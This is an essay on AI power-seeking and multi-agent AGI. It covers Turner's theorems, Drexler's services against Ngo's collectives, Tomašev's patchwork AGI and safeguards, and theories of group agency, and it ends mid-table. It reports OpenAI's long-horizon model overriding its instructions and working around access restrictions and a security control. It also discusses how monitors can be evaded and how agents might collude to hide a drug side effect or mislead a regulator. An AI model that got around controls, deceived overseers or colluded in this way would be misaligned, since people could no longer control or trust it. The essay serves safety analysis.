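For example, suppose a robot can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. If there were 1,000 possible outcomes instead of three, being switched off would be best in only one order in 1,000. So in many environments where an agent can't come back from shutdown, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man. Even if the scoring is nothing like the game's usual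 scoring, the player usually does better by staying alive, because it can then reach many more outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and acts optimally. Real AI systems rarely do, but Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the system from one outcome to another. In one of its examples, a system has six settings and chooses A under one of them and B under the other five. It chooses B under most settings without optimising anything. A system that chooses A under every setting can't be redirected, so the result doesn't apply to it.

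We also can't tell from counting reward functions which ones developers will choose. Developers try to specify good ones, but Turner and colleagues warned that it may be hard to find any that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The researchers also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

Gaining more power can also be a worse way for an agent to pursue its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the second with a probability of 2/3. So a state can be better on average across goals without being the best choice for most of them.

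The theorem's agent also has the largest possible time scale, because it counts every future step equally. A single reward for making 12 units adds nothing to an average over an unlimited future, so the theorem has little relevance to an agent that wants only that reward. But a careless choice of reward can turn this small task into a large goal. If the agent earns a reward at every step for as long as the 12 units exist, it has reason to guard them forever.

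Turner and colleagues also proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal for agents that care less about the future, but this result requires a stricter kind of symmetry in the environment. In their simplest example, an agent whose *γ* is 0 cares only about the next state, so the preference for more options disappears when the rewards of all states follow the same distribution.

### How a small goal could grow

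Developers train AI systems on tasks much smaller than many of the tasks they want done, but Ngo expected the goals agents learn in training to generalise to larger scales. Humans evolved in small groups, with no significant selection for caring about events centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to changing the whole world.

He suggested several ways an AI's goals could grow in scale. An agent might carry its attitudes over from a simulation to the much larger real world. If developers had always rewarded it for accumulating resources, it might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Agents that had competed in a small game might keep trying to outcompete each other. Developers may also want goals to generalise, since an AI chief executive has to weigh the worldwide effects of its choices over years or decades.

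*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how a learned goal can differ from the intended one. Researchers rewarded agents in a toy environment for opening boxes with keys. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still collected keys competently, including ones they could no longer use. Ngo and colleagues point out that making such an agent better at predicting the results of its actions could make matters worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

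The agents in this experiment learned a goal that differed from the intended one but was no larger in scale. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but only indirect evidence that it can produce large-scale ones.

General ability might make an agent more likely to expand its goals. In an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described abstraction, the ability to see a higher-level pattern, as closely linked to intelligence. Developers want an agent to abstract almost everywhere, except from a small goal to a much larger one. Ngo agreed with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that this exception becomes very hard to maintain at the highest levels of intelligence. He was less convinced that it would fail in systems around or somewhat above human level, which might become very useful for research before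 they became good at seeking power.

Grace questioned whether training on fairly short-term goals would naturally produce agents with very long-term ones. She also doubted that an AI system with a goal has to pursue it by every effective route. A thermostat, for example, pushes a room towards a certain temperature. A more ambitious one might also control the windows, and an extreme one would build a mining empire to pay for better heating. Many useful systems may be near the modest end of this range. An AI system running a supermarket chain could forecast demand and make strategic plans without trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because people who run supermarket chains don't do that. Grace thought buyers might prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

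The length of training tasks gives another reason to doubt that AI systems will develop ambitious long-term goals. In 2026, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the usual arguments hadn't convinced him that AI systems were likely to develop misaligned goals. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, part of his reasoning is that developers train models by trial and reward on tasks that last "a week at most", so the natural prediction is that models learn to grab short-term reward. Shah still considered ambitious long-term goals plausible enough to work on preventing them.

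The human example shows that short-range selection can produce long-range goals, but it is a single case, and humans had culture and lifetimes of experience as well as evolution. Shah's argument depends on how developers train AI now. It would weaken if they began to reward models for results that took months to appear, as they might for an AI meant to run a company or a drug programme.

### Long tasks and wider means

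Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal that someone gives them. They compared a model's performance with the performance it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Each term is an average score, and "random" means choosing actions at random. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model actually builds 17. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

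The tests used three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks by taking measurements with random errors, which it could reduce by measuring again. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions and with some of its moves replaced by random ones. Everitt and colleagues first tested the separate skills, such as estimating a height, and then simulated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task.

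In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but still went ahead with a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

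These results measure how hard models work towards a goal, not the scale of that goal. A model could score 1 on every task and still have no goals beyond the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and suggested that training models to finish quickly might have given them a competing background goal. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and OpenAI has since reported almost the opposite problem.

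OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security control that had blocked its first attempt.

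OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained it to remember instructions better over long periods. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work, because a series of actions can be unacceptable even if each one seems fine. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. This is a company's account of its own model, though the failures it reports are unflattering.

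The earlier models behaved like Ngo with his cup, stopping when the task took them outside its usual context, whereas the newer model kept going. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its goal was larger than submitting a result or solving a problem, but it pursued that goal by means its instructions ruled out. When it went after the private solutions, it openly told the user that it was getting around the security control, so it seems to have recognised the limit and crossed it anyway.

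The scale of a model's goal is separate from the length of the tasks it can finish. A model could work for weeks on one proof and then stop, or spend a minute writing a message intended to give it lasting influence. But longer tasks make instrumental goals more useful, as the target of 1,000 units shows, and give a model more time to find a way past a restriction. A company that keeps every agent's goal small may therefore still need to limit how long each agent works and what it can access.

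It may also be hard to check that the goals are small. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, good performance becomes weaker evidence that they are aligned, because behaving well may also serve a system with a different goal. In the earlier example, an agent whose goal is only 12 units starts work at once. An agent with a much larger goal might do the same if it expected people to replace any agent that paused to gather resources.

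## What changes when every member is generally capable

Even if developers could keep every agent's goal small, a group of generally intelligent agents would differ from a network of services. In the drug programme, if the only toxicity service fails, the work stops until someone repairs the service. A collective of general agents can give the job to another member and carry on. This makes the group more reliable but also makes a harmful plan harder to stop.

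### Members that can replace one another

Suppose the programme has 100 members, and each has a 0.05 probability of being willing to help hide a dangerous side effect to get the drug approved. Hiding it takes five skills: altering patient records, adjusting the statistics, rewriting the safety report, avoiding the company's monitoring and answering the regulator's questions. These numbers are only illustrative.

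If the members are specialists who decide independently, with 20 for each skill, the chance that at least one of the 20 is willing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The plan needs a willing member for every skill, so the chance that all five are available is

(1 − 0.95²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.11.

If each of the 100 members has all five skills, one willing member is enough. The chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

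Each group has five willing members on average. Any willing generalist can start the plan alone, but five willing specialists can't carry it out if none of them can alter patient records.

The difference is just as large when people try to intervene. The company can make the plan impossible by removing the 20 specialists who can alter records, but if it removes 90 of the 100 generalists at random, there is still a 0.40 chance that at least one of the remaining ten is willing.

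These are the chances that members could attempt the plan, which could still fail if a willing generalist did some of the work badly or a monitor caught it. The figure for specialists could be too low, because a specialist may contribute to a plan without knowing what its work is for.

A company can get some of the benefit of specialists by restricting what general agents can access. Suppose only 20 agents can open the patient records, another 20 can change the statistics, and so on. If the restrictions hold, one willing agent is no longer enough, and the chance falls back to 0.11. But a general agent is more likely than a toxicity scorer to find a way around a restriction, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did. A general agent could also ask one with the right access for help and give an innocent reason.

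### When members share a model

Copies of one model may not decide independently. If all 100 generalists are copies that always decide alike, the chance that any of them is willing is only 0.05, but if one is willing, all 100 take part.

The same can happen to specialists. If all five types run on one foundation model, and whatever makes one of them willing also makes the others willing, they are no longer independent, even though their skills still differ.

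| Group of 100 members | Chance that the plan can go ahead | Average number willing if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Independent specialists, 20 per skill | 0.11 | About 8 |
| Independent generalists | 0.99 | About 5 |
| Generalist copies that decide alike | 0.05 | 100 |
| Specialists that share a model and decide alike | 0.05 | 100 |

In this example, sharing a model makes the plan less likely among specialists only because there are 20 of them for each skill. With one specialist per skill, the chance that all five are willing is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million, if they decide independently, and one in 20 if they share a model and decide alike. Under these assumptions, sharing a model makes the plan more likely whenever there are 15 or fewer specialists per skill.

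Whether generalist copies that decide alike pose more risk than independent generalists depends on how many members a plan needs. Hiding the side effect takes only one, so the copies are less likely to attempt it. Another plan might need at least 20 willing generalists, perhaps to produce false records faster than reviewers can check them. The chance of finding at least 20 among 100 independent agents is about one in 10 million, compared with one in 20 for copies that decide alike. Even if the copies decide alike only half the time and independently otherwise, the chance is about one in 40.

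Real copies would probably fall in between, since they may have different instructions, memories and information. Copies may also share honest mistakes. If a model is wrong about a certain kind of toxicity test, it may make the same error when it designs a molecule and when it reviews the design. Drexler wanted competing services to check one another, but this works less well if they share a model.

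Tomašev and colleagues list shared origins as one advantage AI groups have over human ones, because copies of a base model should have fewer conflicts. Ngo also expected copies to understand each other well and largely share goals, so people might be able to predict how goal-directed the group is by examining the original agent, which would make testing much easier. But if the test misses a fault in the original, every copy may have it.

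### Planning, reorganising and objecting

In a service network, the broad understanding needed to plan the whole programme is concentrated in the orchestrator, so people know which component to watch most closely. In a collective, any member might be able to plan the programme, including one whose job is to format tables, and replacing the orchestrator doesn't remove that ability from the others.

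Generally capable members can also change how they work together. Ngo argued in *AGIs as collectives* that a group's rules and habits help it solve problems. A well-organised debate, for example, makes it easier to judge which claims are right. If the drug programme's agents noticed that criticism kept arriving too late, they could move the critics to an earlier stage. They could also drop a slow review that people had added for safety.

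Hobson questioned Ngo's view that a single AGI would be more rigid than a group. He argued that much of what makes human brains hard to modify doesn't apply to AI, and he saw no evidence that a single AGI would be hard to restructure. If he is right, this kind of flexibility does little to distinguish a collective from a single AGI, though it still distinguishes a collective from a network of services that each do one job and have no view on how the network should run.

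Training general agents separately may not prevent them from cooperating. Ngo considered a collective whose members had never met in training, so cooperation would depend entirely on whether they could apply their existing skills to a new situation. He found this case hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to living in groups. But applying old skills to new situations is much of what general ability means, so general agents seem far more likely to do this than narrow services.

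The same broad understanding could make a collective safer. A toxicity scorer given a false list of molecules just scores it, but a general agent can compare the safety report with the patient records, notice that the report omits a side effect, and tell someone.

Suppose the company has divided access so that hiding the side effect takes five general agents. One willing agent has to recruit four others, and it asks agents with the right access one at a time. Each agent it asks agrees with a probability of 0.05. Half of those that refuse report the request, so the chance of a report is 0.475. The chance of finding the next recruit before anyone reports the plan is

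0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 0.095.

The chance of finding all four is about 0.095⁴, or one in 12,000. With these assumptions, the generalists are much safer than the independent specialists, for whom the chance was 0.11. The specialists' figure assumes willing members can find each other without alerting anyone, which would be easier if the other members couldn't recognise the plan.

Members of a collective can protect against a harmful plan by objecting to it or reporting it, but only if the plan needs several agents. An agent that can act alone never has to reveal its plan to the others. This protection also requires members to decide independently, because if they are copies that decide alike, none will object when the others are willing. Finally, an agent that notices a problem must be able to report it to someone who will act on it.

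### Deploying part of a group

Ngo pointed out that when members have different skills, the group could be much more agentic than any of them. He used "agentic" to refer to six traits, including long-range planning and flexibility. One member might be good at long-term planning, another at predicting people's reactions and a third at carrying out instructions. Ngo thought this division of skills might make it easier to deploy subsets of the collective safely.

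For example, the drug company could use the agents that know chemistry and leave out those that can make long-term plans. A group without the members that can alter patient records can't hide the side effect. If the company instead deployed just 20 of the independent generalists, there would still be a 0.64 chance that at least one was willing to carry out the plan and had every skill it needed.

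But the same property makes it harder to judge a specialised group from its parts. If one member can plan far ahead and another can act, testing each alone may reveal little about what they can do once connected. The group may also get a skill it lacks from outside, for instance from another company's agent. So deploying a subset of the members is safer only if the company deploying them also controls which outside agents they can use.

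### General models in narrow jobs

Drexler's services were easier to keep apart because he expected developers to train many of them separately. That becomes wasteful when training is expensive. If training a model for one task costs $1 billion, training separate models for 100 tasks costs $100 billion. A foundation model might instead cost $50 billion to train and $100 million to adapt to each task, or $60 billion for all 100. The first task costs far more this way, but each later one costs a tenth of what a separate model would.

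This also changes the order in which AI takes over work. With separate models, companies would start with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and reach the expensive ones much later. A good enough foundation model could make many tasks cheap to automate at about the same time. People would then have less time to learn from the first services before general systems became widespread.

High training costs also mean that only a few companies can build the best foundation models, so many apparently separate products will be built on the same few models and may inherit their faults. This has some benefit for safety, because governments and researchers have fewer models to examine, but only if their examinations are good enough to find the faults.

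Developers still have reasons to specialise AI systems now that foundation models exist. A broad model generally costs more to run than one that does a single job, so a developer may compress a translation model until it is only as capable as translation requires. An AI that runs a company needs much broader knowledge, and the loss in performance from narrowing it could outweigh the savings on computing.

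How developers make a model specialise therefore matters for safety. An instruction such as "You score molecules for toxicity" gives a general model a narrow job but leaves its other abilities in place. Limiting the model's access restricts its actions but not its reasoning. A much smaller model may lack the ability to plan a clinical trial. Only the smaller model matches the specialists in the original calculation, but a company could list any of the three as a toxicity service.

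Companies already run general models in very large numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks its use of Claude models in its own research. The journalist Aditya Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

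Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level AI can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This takes much broader ability than scoring molecules, so in this respect the agents are more like members of Ngo's collective than Drexler's services. But their number alone doesn't show that they form a collective, since 30,000 agents could be working together on a few large projects or separately on 30,000 small ones. Anthropic also says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

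The company relies heavily on automated monitoring to supervise the agents. A monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out. In August, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of these reach a person.

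These are Anthropic's own figures, and a low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour. If a monitor uses the same foundation model as the agents it checks, it may also share their blind spots. The monitoring is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which matters when no single action looks serious.

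### General ability from a patchwork

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues argued that a patchwork AGI, a group of agents that is generally intelligent as a whole, might appear before any single agent was generally intelligent. Individual models could reason at PhD level on some hard problems but made embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. A group could cover these gaps by sending each part of a task to the agent with the right skill or tool.

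They also thought that cost would encourage specialisation. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if prices fall, a specialised model may remain slightly cheaper. An agent's *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and guides its work, can also make the agent better in one field and worse in others.

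The cost argument for specialists is strongest for tasks that companies repeat many times. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task, while a specialist costs 10 cents but takes $90,000 to develop. The specialist pays for itself after 100,000 tasks. If the general model's price falls to 20 cents and the specialist's stays the same, breaking even takes 900,000 tasks. As general agents get cheaper, they could therefore take over many less frequent tasks, while specialists remain in high-volume work such as translation.

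A patchwork also needs its agents to find and communicate with one another. Developers have created shared standards for this, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards for it.

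The change could be sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator, because the same agents might then accomplish much more without any of them improving. People could also supply abilities that the agents lack, for example by doing physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the system as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow tasks.

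With a patchwork of agents, there would be no single new model to test, so Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also track how difficult those tasks are, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

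A patchwork may not come first. Developers often build specialised agents from general models, so a single model might become generally intelligent before a network of weaker ones does. The long-horizon model that OpenAI described in 2026 could already work alone for very long periods, which weakens one reason for dividing up a task. A network of generally intelligent models could still be cheaper or more capable than a single one, but it would be closer to a collective AGI than to a patchwork.

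### Safeguards for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They want agents to work in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Approved channels would connect it to the outside world, and people would check consequential actions before they took effect.

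Several of the market rules would limit what a general agent could do on its own. An agent would register for a role, such as data analyst, and receive only the access that role required. Barriers between parts of the market could force an agent that runs code to go through a monitored gateway when it calls one that retrieves data. In the drug programme, such rules could stop one agent from both altering the patient records and adjusting the statistics.

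Other rules would make agents and their owners answerable for harm. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A record that nobody could secretly change would help investigators trace harm through a long chain of agents.

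Prices could discourage behaviour that harms the rest of the network. For instance, an agent might fill a shared database with repeated information, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging a high fee if 95% of what the agent adds is already in the database and a low fee if the information is new and others can verify it. They also warn that safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified agents.

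The market would also have circuit breakers like those that pause trading on a stock exchange. Unusual activity might first lead to higher charges or slower access for a few agents, and in serious cases to a pause on all non-essential activity. Shutting down one agent wouldn't be enough if it had already passed its work to others, so overseers would need to track and stop the delegated work too.

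Safety and usefulness conflict because the network has economic value only if it can affect the outside world, and each channel through which it does so could also let something harmful through. Human checks may not resolve the conflict, since a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people doing them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend building and testing several market designs, starting with narrow and controllable uses.

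They expect the layers to work well together if their failures are largely unrelated. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of harmful plans. If the misses are independent, only 1 harmful plan in 10,000 gets through all four, but if every layer misses the same plans, 1 in 10 gets through. Using the same foundation model for the agents, the monitors and the AI overseers could therefore remove much of the benefit of having several layers.

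Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate transactions between agents instead of having to understand one system's reasoning. This argument works well for a patchwork of specialists, which have to exchange work to get anything complicated done. But a general agent can do more of the work itself. If it has enough access to hide the side effect without help, there may be no transaction to regulate, and the company has to rely on controls over that agent's behaviour and access.

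## When a group has a goal that none of its members has

A company could examine every agent in its drug programme, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still have a group that works towards something harmful. The group would then have a harmful collective goal, which is a goal that predicts how the group behaves as a whole, whether or not any member holds it. Collective goals can have different origins, and the origin determines where the company should look for the fault.

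### Where a group's goal comes from

In the simplest case, people assign a goal to the whole group and divide it into parts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a software project with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The agents do different work, but they have no objectives of their own and exist only to develop the code. A drug programme made of services is similar. The company arranged the services to win approval for the drug, though the toxicity scorer doesn't have that goal itself. If the collective goal is harmful, the company can find the fault in its own instructions.

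A collective goal might also arise from how members interact, without anyone assigning it. Suppose the company rewards a designer agent for molecules that pass the safety tests and a testing agent for making the tests cheaper. The testing agent drops the expensive tests, and the designer moves towards molecules whose dangers only those tests would reveal. An observer might conclude that the pair is trying to get dangerous molecules approved, although neither agent has that aim. Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups with goals distinct from their members' could be designed or could emerge from markets of AI services.

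Finally, the members may share a goal of their own that nobody assigned. If every agent is a copy of a model that learned in training to value approval above everything else, the group will pursue approval because each copy does. A careful enough examination of one copy could reveal this goal, but not a goal that exists only in the interaction between agents. Goals of that second kind are therefore the greatest threat to a safety plan that checks agents one at a time.

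### A group that decides against all its members

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies and courts. He uses an account he developed with Philip Pettit, in which an agent represents how things are, has a goal for how they should be, and can act on both. A drug company, for example, may believe that a rival is ahead, aim to reach the market first and hire more chemists.

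Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same for states. List thinks we should take these descriptions literally. He argues that if we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because calling them an agent explains nothing. Cooperation isn't enough either. Workers on strike act together, but the agents are still the individual workers. But a company can be a group agent even if its managers disagree deeply about its direction.

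*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) uses a vote to show how far a group's view can depart from its members' views. In the example, three workers who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. The same gap could arise between three AI reviewers' individual views and their group's view when deciding whether to release a batch of a new drug. Suppose the reviewers agree that a batch must be pure, contain the right dose and stay stable in storage.

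| Reviewer | Pure? | Right dose? | Stable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reviewers vote on the release itself, they unanimously reject it. If they instead vote on each of the three conditions and release any batch that passes all three votes, they release the batch even though every reviewer thinks they shouldn't.

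This can happen often. Suppose each reviewer independently affirms each condition with a probability of 2/3. Three reviewers who vote on the conditions will then release about 41% of batches, while three who vote directly on release will release about 21%. The two methods give different results for roughly one batch in five. In about one batch in 50, all three conditions pass even though every reviewer opposes release. With 101 reviewers, a vote on the conditions would release over 99% of batches, nearly always against the wishes of most reviewers.

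These figures depend on the reviewers judging independently. If the reviewers are copies that always judge alike, the two methods always give the same result, because every copy shares the majority's view.

Pettit calls the choice between the methods the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. It could also restore consistency by keeping the vote against release and reversing the majority's view on one of the conditions.

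Contradictions can also build up over time. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. A majority may favour the extra spending even if each member's views are consistent. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't tolerate this for long, because actions based on contradictory judgements won't all serve that purpose. The group will often have to let its earlier decisions settle later ones, whatever its members now think.

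The drug vote shows that a group can make a judgement that none of its members makes. Pettit extends this to intentions. Once the reviewers have voted on the conditions, their procedure commits the group to releasing the batch, before any reviewer intends to help release it. But having a goal takes more than one decision, because the group must keep choosing whatever serves the same result as its circumstances change. Pettit requires a group agent to have a shared purpose and to keep its judgements and actions consistent over time. In the drug example, the company supplied both the purpose and the voting rule. The example therefore shows how a group could act against the wishes of all its members, but not how it could acquire a purpose that nobody gave it.

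Other researchers doubt that such votes reveal group agents. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the formal conditions List and Pettit use in their wider argument neither describe how groups form judgements nor set a standard that groups ought to meet. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions, not about what kinds of minds exist. Even if that is right, the company has a practical problem, because changing the voting rule can release a batch that every reviewer opposed.

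### When one agent can stand in for many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) test for a group agent by asking whether treating the group as a single goal-directed agent predicts its behaviour. This doesn't require settling what the group's members think. The approach resembles a test by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which List also uses, where something counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming it has beliefs and goals.

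Their account starts with a model of causes and effects. Some variables in the model stand for events, such as a report to the regulator or the regulator's decision. Others stand for the rules that produce those events, including each agent's policy.

Part of the system is an agent if its policy responds rationally to a utility function *U*, whatever the other rules in the system happen to be. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a standard in which the agent always chooses a best response:

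*π* ∈ arg max E[*U* | *π′*, *c*]

Here *c* stands for all the other rules, and the maximum runs over every policy *π′* the agent could have. The formula requires the agent's actual policy *π* to be one of those with the highest expected utility.

This definition alone is too broad. If *U* gives every outcome the same value, every policy is equally good, so even a rock counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose policy changes between at least two settings of the other rules. A toxicity scorer that gives different scores to different molecules is still following the same policy, so a change in output alone isn't enough. Its policy would change if it began to give the same molecules lower scores because the company had started to reward approvals.

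The next step is to replace several members with one agent in a simpler, higher-level model. This requires a translation that turns the members' actions into an action by the group, and changes to the members into changes to the group. The simpler model is valid if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

P(translated behaviour of the members after *y*) = P(behaviour in the simpler model after the translation of *y*).

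If we alter the group's members, the simpler model must predict the group's new behaviour with the correct probabilities once we translate the alteration into the model's terms. A model that only fits the group's past behaviour might fail this test as soon as someone changes a member's preferences or the environment.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the account to *actor-critic* systems, a common design for AI that learns from rewards. The critic's objective is to accurately predict the reward that each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the objective of maximising the actual reward.

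Suppose an actor in the drug programme can send the regulator a full report or one that plays down a side effect, and the system earns a reward of 1 if the regulator approves the drug. A regulator who feels confident about the drug approves it with a probability of 0.9, and one who doesn't approves it with a probability of 0.2. The full report makes the regulator confident with a probability of 0.3, and the misleading one with a probability of 0.6. The expected rewards are

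full report: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

misleading report: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

An accurate critic predicts these values, so the actor sends the misleading report. If the regulator becomes more suspicious and the misleading report inspires confidence only 10% of the time, its expected reward falls to 0.27. The critic then revises its prediction and the actor switches to the full report, so the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that wants approval.

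The actor and the critic together have reason to influence the regulator's confidence, but a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither does when it is applied to each separately. Earlier researchers had suggested that a single-agent model might describe the pair, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the model is valid for a system that makes one decision.

The actor and critic show that a collective goal needn't belong to any member. But the developers chose the reward and connected the two parts to make the system pursue it, so the example doesn't show that such a goal would form by accident.

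### Shared goals and fixed policies

Agents with the same goal may not act as one agent, as a counterexample from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose plan A or plan B. The outcome is worth 2 to each if both choose B, 1 to each if both choose A, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick B, but two separate agents can get stuck on A because neither gains by switching alone.

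A single-agent model would therefore sometimes predict wrongly, even though the agents want exactly the same thing. If each agent understands what the other wants and assumes it will respond sensibly, both choose B and the problem disappears. So when members share a goal that nobody assigned them, how well they pursue it as a group depends partly on how well they anticipate one another.

Jørgensen and colleagues also identify groups that can't form a non-trivial agent. Their Proposition 16 has three conditions:

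- The higher-level model is valid, and people could produce every setting of its rules by changing something in the detailed system.
- The translation keeps all the information about the situation in which the group acts, so that it never merges two different situations into one.
- Each member's policy stays the same whatever the other rules in the system are.

When these conditions hold, the group isn't a non-trivial agent in the higher-level model. The proof is that if no member changes how it responds to a given situation, their combined response to that situation can't change either. The condition about information is necessary because the higher-level model might describe two situations in the same way even though members treat them differently. If one of those situations then becomes more common, the group will seem to have changed its policy when no member has.

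The proposition gives some support to Drexler's preference for services that stay fixed after release. A toxicity scorer, a dose calculator and a report formatter with fixed policies can't combine into a system that revises its policy when the company changes what it rewards. That protection ends if the company retrains the services whenever it is unhappy with the programme's results, because their policies then respond to the rest of the system.

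A fixed policy can also be flexible. A chess program whose code never changes can still respond to any move. A language model may behave quite differently after it reads a message about new rewards, even though nobody has retrained it. If that message is part of the situation in the causal model, the policy has stayed the same and the proposition still applies. The group could do a lot of harm without being a non-trivial agent in this technical sense.

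### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how closely different voting rules come to producing one. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*U* = *a*·*q* − *b*·*q*² − *d*·*Q*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose as the world total rises.

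The researchers then reduced how much various citizens gained from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. For each set of changes, they worked out where the votes would settle, with every citizen taking the choices of all the others into account. They also built a simpler model in which each country is one agent. Its utility has the same form as a citizen's, with *A*, *B* and *D* in place of *a*, *b* and *d*, so its best choice is

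*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)·*Q*.

A country that gains more from pollution therefore pollutes more, and it cuts back as the world total rises. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes so that it could translate the citizens' preferences into those of their country. They tested it on 500 more sets and compared its errors with those of a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

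The paper tests three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty their best strategy. Each country then chooses the level of pollution that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, a country adopts the middle vote. Under random dictator, it follows the preferences of one citizen picked at random.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when countries are agents | Change in error |
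|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
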